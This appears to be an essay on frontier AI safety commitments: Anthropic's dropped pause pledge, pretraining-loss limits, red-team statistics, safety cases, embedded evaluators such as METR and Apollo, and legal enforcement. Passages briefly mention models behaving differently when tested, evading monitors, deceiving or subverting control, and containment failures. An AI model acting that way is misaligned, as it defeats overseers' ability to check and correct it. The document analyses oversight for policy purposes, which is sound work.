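Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become overwhelmingly capable, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. Anthropic would presumably also decide which models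 advance the frontier. Still, the promise has a clear trigger and a clear duty, and Amodei said that the wait might grow.

The policy did not oblige Anthropic to take any of these steps, so they show more willingness to slow down than a reader of version 3.4 might have expected. For the same reason, Anthropic could reverse them at any time without breaking a promise in the policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. This is also a conditional promise, but it specifies no threshold or test, and only Anthropic would judge whether the condition had been met.

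### Revision and evasion

Developers defend their changes by saying that a rule written before much was known should improve as people learn. Anthropic has always called its policy a living document. In 2023 its models were mostly chat programs, but by 2026 they could operate computers and carry out long tasks, so a company that still followed its 2023 rules exactly would be protecting against the wrong dangers. Some revisions also made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 gave the trust power over the choice of outside reviewers, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public risk report.

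A fair test of a change to a promise is whether it responds to something the company learned about the danger or to the burden of keeping its word. Anthropic passed this test in 2024 when it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had come to believe that the ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not justify them. The removal of the pause in 2026 is a mixed case. The difficulty of measuring thresholds was new knowledge, but uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous hardly justifies removing the commitment to pause if it is.

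The argument about competition was not new. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and by its own account it recognised then that one company probably could not meet the highest safety levels alone. It hoped governments would step in by the time it mattered. They did not, which is disappointing but is not new information about AI. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Hermle and Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments.

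I think the criticism is mostly right, though Anthropic chose the more honest way to retreat. It changed the rule openly, before declaring that it had reached a higher level, and explained why. It could instead have formally kept the promise and repeatedly found that its models fell just short of the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, his account fits the incentive that Coglianese and Lazer described, in which a firm that must act on what it finds has a reason not to look. Anthropic may have found it easier to announce in November that it had met its threshold because doing so no longer required it to stop.

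A better amendment clause could let a company revise its policy as it learns without letting it drop a commitment at the last minute. Changes that strengthen the policy could take effect at once, while changes that weaken it would need a notice period or approval from someone outside the company. With six months' notice, Anthropic's old promise to pause would have expired in August 2026, before the November filing. With a year's notice, it would have lasted until February 2027, and Anthropic would have had to show in November that its safeguards were adequate, pause, or openly break its promise.

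## Measuring capability, safeguards and risk

If Anthropic's promise to pause had still applied in November 2026, someone would have had to decide whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Checking an outcome commitment can mean measuring how capable a model is, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains with them in place. Capability is the easiest to measure, and the remaining risk is by far the hardest.

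### Test scores

Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An auditor with access to the model can run the tasks again, so a score is easy to verify. Interpreting the score is harder. A model that fails may have lacked the right tools or instructions, so a low score does not prove that it lacks the ability. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Once the best models all score close to 100 percent, a benchmark can no longer show which is more capable.

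A composite index gets around that ceiling by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, assigns each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. It assumes roughly that

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Take $a = 1$ and two models with capabilities of 4 and 6. On a benchmark of difficulty 0 they score 98.2 and 99.8 percent, which looks like a tie. On one of difficulty 5 they score 27 and 73 percent. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can follow progress for years, even if each benchmark is useful only for months.

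However, an average can hide a jump in the ability that matters. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, gave one unreleased Anthropic model a lead of only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the same model scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left many general skills out of the model because it wanted the model for internal work. Under a pause tied to the index, this model would have counted as a small step, although Anthropic wrote its AI research threshold for this kind of ability.

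A developer that promises not to train a model above some capability level also needs a forecast, because it can't run the tests until it has trained the model. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that a simple power law describes the relationship between training budget and scores on several popular benchmarks well, provided the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. This gives some grounds for optimism about forecasting benchmark scores from a training budget, which researchers had generally thought unreliable.

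Such forecasts are only as reliable as the link between training budget and capability, which changes as training methods improve. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and often far less. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have applied to most of that year's Claude models.

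### Limits based on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to set shared safety standards. This measure avoids both the choice of tasks and the reliance on compute.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The developer measures the model's loss on text kept out of training. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 90 percent has a loss of 0.11. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing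 between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and says he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to work less well at that point.

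A great advantage of measuring loss is that it reflects the quality of the whole pretraining process. If a developer finds a better algorithm, its loss falls even though its compute hasn't changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thought this made loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, since a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

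OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old pace, OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new pace it would take about seven weeks, and a single new model could skip the window. Developers would therefore have to agree on the limit and the milestone well before any model reached the window.

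The numbers may be unreliable. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports Ord's view but expresses doubt about it.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second model appears to be far past a limit of 0.70 that the first has only just reached. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are probably right, because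 the total loss can be divided by the number of characters instead. But the models would also have to be tested on the same text. An auditor would have to keep that text secret and run every company's models, because companies that had the text could train on it.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

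His main objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the scores he used from Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and would have hit a limit sooner, but it scores 137 to o3's 149. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, yet its pretraining was hardly any better as measured by loss. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

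Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat very easily, by adjusting training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays as capable as before. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other plausible measures were easier to game. His view has some merit, since training on questions like those in a benchmark is common and hard to prove. But companies are usually tempted to game benchmarks to make a model look stronger, while a company facing a limit wants its model to look weaker, which is easier with almost any measure.

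The third drawback is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warned that labs could use the delay to find better ways to train. Lifland saw the same problem in rules that delay only training runs.

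Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with the waiting period Amodei proposed for new models. Pachocki had also mentioned "other measurements", so the two scientists are closer than the headlines about their exchange imply. Kaplan's list covers more of what matters, but his additions are all harder to measure than loss.

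Neither proposal settles how a developer would show that going past a limit is safe. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence of this or is likely to find out soon. Such evidence would have to come from tests of safeguards.

### When an attack fails

To test a safeguard, a developer hires a red team, a group of people who try to defeat it. If the team succeeds, that proves the safeguard has a weakness, but a failure is much harder to interpret.

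Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get past a filter and none works. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. The result rules out a success rate much above 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But even at 1 percent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, and if 10,000 people try once each, about 100 will succeed.

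Using a red-team result to predict real attacks assumes that attackers behave like the red team. Attackers may have more time, and someone who finds a way past the safeguards can publish it. A red-team result is more useful as a measure of how much effort the safeguards withstood. It can show that a skilled team of a given size, with a given kind of access, failed to get past them in a given number of weeks. A developer can promise that much and an auditor can check it, but it doesn't show what a larger team would achieve in a year.

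Red teams also tend to test too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A red team cannot check those procedures by attacking only the public product.

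### What a safety case adds

A safety case combines such results into an argument that a reviewer can follow. It starts with a claim, for example that a model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon, and supports it with narrower claims and evidence for each.

Combining the claims exposes assumptions that tests of individual safeguards don't check. Suppose a developer has a filter, a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns across conversations, and a team that bans suspicious accounts, and each misses a tenth of dangerous users. If the misses are independent, one dangerous user in a thousand gets past all three. If the same trick defeats the filter and the monitor, and the team acts only on the monitor's alerts, one in ten does. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both cases, so the reviewer has to ask for evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

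Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made an argument of this kind. It concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and found it inadequate. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

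METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work in question. The conclusion was right, but the report did not adequately support it. An outcome commitment should specify whether it requires low risk or an adequate case that the risk is low. A developer that had promised not to proceed without an adequate safety case should have had to wait, even though its model was safe, while one that had promised only low risk could have proceeded on evidence it had not supplied.

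A reviewer can at least make it harder for a company to change the record unnoticed. METR published its original review alongside a revised one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company first submitted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

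### Three hundred quiet months

A limit on the remaining risk would make many of these arguments unnecessary if anyone could measure the risk directly. The obvious way is to count the months in which nothing terrible happens. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance $p$ in every month, whatever happened before. The chance of $n$ months without one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible after $n$ quiet months, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would make such a quiet record only 5 percent likely:

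$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The approximation is good once $n$ is more than about 30.

| Months without a catastrophe | Highest plausible monthly rate | The same rate over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 12 | 22% | 95% |
| 48 | 6% | 53% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 11% |
| 3,600 | 0.08% | 1% |

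A developer would need about 300 months (25 years) without an incident to show from experience alone that the rate is below 1 percent a month. Even that would be weak assurance, because a risk of 1 percent a month compounds to about 11 percent over a year and 70 percent over a decade. Showing that the risk is below 1 percent a year would take about 300 years.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. The roughly 48 months since ChatGPT's release are consistent with a monthly risk of 6 percent or one in a billion, and they provide little evidence about which is closer to the truth.

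In practice a developer has even less evidence, because its models keep changing. Years of safe use of a chatbot are poor evidence about the safety of a system that can run a research project. A developer that counts only its latest model may have two months of experience, which is too little to rule out any monthly rate below 78 percent. Pooling the experience of several developers helps less than the added months suggest. Five developers accumulate 300 months in five years, but if each has a monthly rate of 1 percent, their combined rate is nearly 5 percent. Their models are also similar enough to share the same flaws.

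Engineers who deal with rare accidents usually study the smaller failures that could lead to them. Suppose a developer has a containment failure about once every six months. The monthly risk of catastrophe is about 0.02 percent if one in a thousand such failures would become a catastrophe, and 1.7 percent if one in ten would. The developer can count its containment failures, and an auditor can check the count. But nobody has observed what fraction of them would become catastrophes, and the developer needs that fraction to know whether it is keeping to a monthly limit of 1 percent.

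### How to audit a judgement

That number has to come from experts. METR (2025) planned to assess the risk that companies would lose control of their AI by drawing on real-world impacts, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. An auditor can check much of this process, including whether the experts saw all the relevant evidence and whether the company chose experts likely to agree with it.

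The rule for combining experts' estimates also needs to be fixed in advance. If one expert puts the monthly risk at 0.1 percent and another at 5 percent, the ordinary average is 2.6 percent. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for probabilities that differ by large factors, is 0.7 percent. A company under a 1 percent limit could pass or fail depending on which method it chose after seeing the estimates.

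An auditor could also test the experts on questions that will be resolved soon, such as how many times models will evade a monitor next quarter, and place more trust in those who forecast well. But such tests have little power at low probabilities. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1 percent chance. If the expert is right, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance of each is 3 percent, there is still about a 5 percent chance that none will. So a clean record over 100 forecasts doesn't reliably distinguish an expert who is right from one whose estimates are three times too low. It also doesn't show whether skill at forecasting small incidents carries over to catastrophes.

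An auditor can say whether a risk estimate is well informed or badly argued, but not whether it is correct. For now, therefore, a developer that promises to keep risk below a stated figure is promising that assessors following a specified procedure will judge the risk to be below it.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An outside group can assess this more easily than the risk of catastrophe because it leaves plenty of evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though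 Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was the AECI, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

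Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling, which lies well inside all those ranges. METR's evidence would trigger a promise that takes effect once a doubling is plausible, but it falls far short of triggering one that requires evidence ruling out anything lower. Few promises specify which standard of proof applies, and when the uncertainty is this wide, the choice of standard matters more than another month of measurement would.

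The assessment did uncover information missing from Anthropic's public documents. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of this uncertainty.

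Readers cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

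Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is serious, since a policy of pacing should keep detailed accounts of how to accelerate AI research from spreading. But as a result, the public must now trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. It would be better still if a second group could see the same evidence and report whether it agreed. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret the data, so a second group might well reach a different conclusion.

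### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access of an employee, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had described. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot did not fulfil the pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different commitment, made under an agreement called the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's promise.

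OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for project scope, secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and dispute resolution. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares the terms of METR's work at Anthropic with those described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

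| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Staff | Equivalent to about 2.5 full-time people | Six people | Some of its team, on site |
| Question | How much does AI speed up AI research? | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? |
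| Publication | Conclusions, with a description of what Anthropic redacted | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on its work | Independent findings for the company and the public |

Apollo has the most time. If all six people work full time, they will put in about two years of labour in total, compared with about six months for METR at Anthropic. They will look at training, testing and internal use, which addresses Apollo's own complaint about evaluators who see only the finished model. Transluce's task is narrower but important for outcome commitments, because a developer's promise to stop if its tests reveal deception depends on those tests being able to detect it.

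"Employee level" is an ambiguous standard because an engineer and a receptionist can see very different things. A developer could make a more useful promise if it listed the systems, records and people an assessor may consult, and let the assessor report any refusal. Apollo secured part of this through its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly. Readers should at least be able to learn if OpenAI keeps something important from the team.

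## What gives a commitment legal force

An assessor who finds that a developer has broken a promise can publish that finding, but only a court or regulator can force the developer to pay or stop. The evidence they need depends on the kind of duty the promise created.

Lawyers in the French tradition distinguish a duty to make an effort from a duty to achieve a result. A surgeon normally promises careful treatment, not a cure, so a patient who sues has to prove that the surgeon was careless, and a failed operation doesn't prove that. A haulier who agrees to deliver a piano promises a result, so the customer only has to show that the piano never came. The haulier is then liable unless it can prove that something beyond its control, such as a flood, made delivery impossible.

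The International Court of Justice applied the same distinction to the Paris climate agreement in an advisory opinion of July 2025. Submitting a national climate plan is a duty of result, so a complaining state would only have to show that the plan was missing. Taking measures to meet the plan's targets is a duty of effort, which the court calls a duty of conduct. A country that misses its target has not necessarily broken the treaty, and a complaining state would have to show that the country had not tried as hard as it reasonably could.

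A regulator would call a pledge to give 20 percent of compute to research a rule about means. In law it looks more like a duty of result, because the developer keeps the pledge only if the research gets that compute.

| Promise | Kind of duty | What a claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of compute goes to safety | Result | The share was below a fifth |
| "Sufficient resources" go to safety | Effort | A reasonable company would have given more |
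| No release without a named safeguard | Result | The company released the model without it |
| The company works to keep risk low | Effort | It took less care than a reasonable company would |
| The yearly chance of catastrophe stays below 1% | Result | The chance was 1% or more |

A duty of result helps a claimant only if somebody can observe the result. Nobody could prove in court that the chance of a catastrophe was 2 percent rather than 1 percent. A claimant could prove that a company released a model without the promised safeguards, or that it spent less compute on safety than it pledged. The release is public, but the safety share of compute is recorded in the company's private logs and depends on which projects count as safety. A court can order the company to hand over its logs, but it would have more trouble deciding what the company meant by "safety" if the pledge never defined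 it.

### Sixteen companies and no penalty

Many of the promises AI companies have made to governments never had legal force. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models in tests, protecting model weights and empowering their trust and safety teams. The White House set no penalty for failing to meet them and no way to monitor progress.

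Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, counting only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers each independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

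OpenAI came top with 83 percent, Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was about 53 percent. On securing model weights the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but with 11 companies at zero and none above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21 percent.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores the same as a company with no security. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and publishing some details of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them.

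The scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. That commitment accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so the companies without such models gained 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score, from a commitment that didn't apply to them. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done to meet it.

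The commitment to empower trust and safety teams was the closest to a spending promise. To score the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or enough authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, both because of the authority they gave their teams rather than any published budget. OpenAI failed, although it had pledged a fifth of its compute to alignment research the same month it signed.

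A court would need better evidence than these scores, but the documents behind them could help a claimant. Once a company has publicly described its safety practices, anyone who can show that the description is false may have a case, even if the original commitment was voluntary.

### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, can act against a company that deceives its customers. It has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

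The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2012, Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating that order. The case illustrates a weakness of this route, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking the order that follows.

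A false spending percentage is easy to disprove but may not matter enough to customers to support a legal claim. If a company advertises that 20 percent of its compute goes to safety and its logs show 8 percent, it could reply that nobody chooses a chatbot by its maker's research budget. Customers care much more about results, such as whether a chatbot is safe for their children, but a court may dismiss a word like "safe" as sales talk. The most enforceable statement is therefore a specific one about the product, such as that it blocks a certain kind of request.

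Breaking a promise about the future is not automatically deceptive, because companies may honestly change their plans. The FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it still claimed to be keeping the promise after it had stopped. A later assurance that the company is keeping its pledge can therefore create more legal risk than the original pledge.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many can seek fines for a first violation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general modeled their suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. Their complaint concerns the product's effects on its users, the area where consumer law is strongest.

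### Misleading investors

According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. When a company sells shares to the public, many more people can sue it over false statements. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important falsehood in the registration documents without proving that the company lied on purpose. For most later statements, they must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

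Congress shields many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits if the company attaches proper warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings from that rule. Anthropic disclosed in a revised prospectus, where the stricter standards apply, that it had met its AI research threshold.

A false spending percentage is a better case for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) than for shareholders, because regulators don't need to prove that investors lost money. A stated percentage is a plain fact that a company can check before publishing, which helps a securities lawsuit. But investors usually sue over losses, and a company that promised 20 percent of its compute and spent 8 percent had more left for products. Its shares might not fall when the truth came out, and might even rise.

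False statements about results can cost investors a lot of money once there has been an accident. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after two fatal crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. For AI, such a case may come too late to be much use, because it would follow the kind of harm that the promise was supposed to prevent.

Estimates of risk raise a further problem because they are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in registration documents does not count as a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. A developer that told investors it believed catastrophic risk was very low, without mentioning that its own safety staff had concluded the opposite, could be liable even if no catastrophe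 happened.

### Contracts and undertakings

A pledge on a company's blog is not normally a contract, because nobody has given anything in return for it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise anyway if someone reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. A researcher who turned down another job because a company had promised the team a fixed share of compute might have an argument, though a court would be more likely to award lost earnings than to make the company provide the compute.

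A developer could make the same promise in a contract with a large customer or a government. If it gave safety research 15 percent of its compute instead of 20, the customer could prove the breach from the logs but would struggle to show what the missing compute had cost it. The parties could fix a sum beforehand, such as $10 million for each missing percentage point, or $50 million here. But American courts don't enforce penalties in contracts, so the sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss. Such an estimate would be hard to defend for safety research.

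A promise not to release a model without a named safeguard fits contract law better. The customer could ask a court to forbid the release, and the judge would not have to calculate damages.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have obtained promises of this kind from OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and they had the power to challenge its October 2025 restructuring, so OpenAI accepted their terms in order to go ahead. Under those terms, a safety committee controlled by the nonprofit can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would permit the release. On safety questions, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

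An attorney general with a signed undertaking doesn't have to prove that a customer was misled or an investor lost money to enforce it. But these terms mostly concern who makes decisions. The committee is allowed to halt a release but not required to, so a reckless decision to go ahead would not necessarily break the agreement. The terms also don't set a share of compute for safety, although the attorneys general could have checked such a figure fairly easily by demanding the company's records.

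### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging among lawmakers on requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks.

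| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | No requirement |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | No requirement |
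| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, go ahead with a model only if those risks are acceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Under the code, "appropriate" staff, money and compute, with no amount |

Signing the EU code is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the fines are for breaking the Act itself. Of these texts, only the code mentions compute for safety work, but it calls for an "appropriate" allocation, which makes this a duty of effort. To prove a breach, the European Commission would have to show how much compute would have been appropriate.

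SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. No developer has to put a 20 percent pledge in its framework, but a large developer that included one and then spent 8 percent would violate state law. The same is true of a promise to pause. California would not have to show that the broken promise mattered to customers or cost investors money, which removes the main obstacles in consumer and securities law.

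A company can lower its legal risk under SB 53 by promising less. "We will devote adequate resources to safety" is much harder to violate than "we will devote 20 percent". A developer can also amend its framework, as long as it publishes any important change within 30 days and explains the reason. A promise is therefore binding only while it remains in the framework, and whether it stays there depends on the company's own amendment clause.

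SB 53 may also cover fewer models than it appears to. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. If Sam McCandlish counted operations the same way when describing the training compute of Anthropic's models, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

The American fines are small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.002 percent of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. If breaking a promise let a company release a model a week early, and that week was worth $20 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. A European fine could, because a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion would risk up to €1.5 billion.

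New York came closest to setting a limit on risk. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without the ban and with lower fines. The ban would have been difficult to enforce, because the state would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable before anything had gone wrong, but it would have applied regardless of what a company had written in its framework.

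### When rivals promise together

A company may be unwilling to slow down unless its competitors do the same, and American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of the other three responded favourably in public. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

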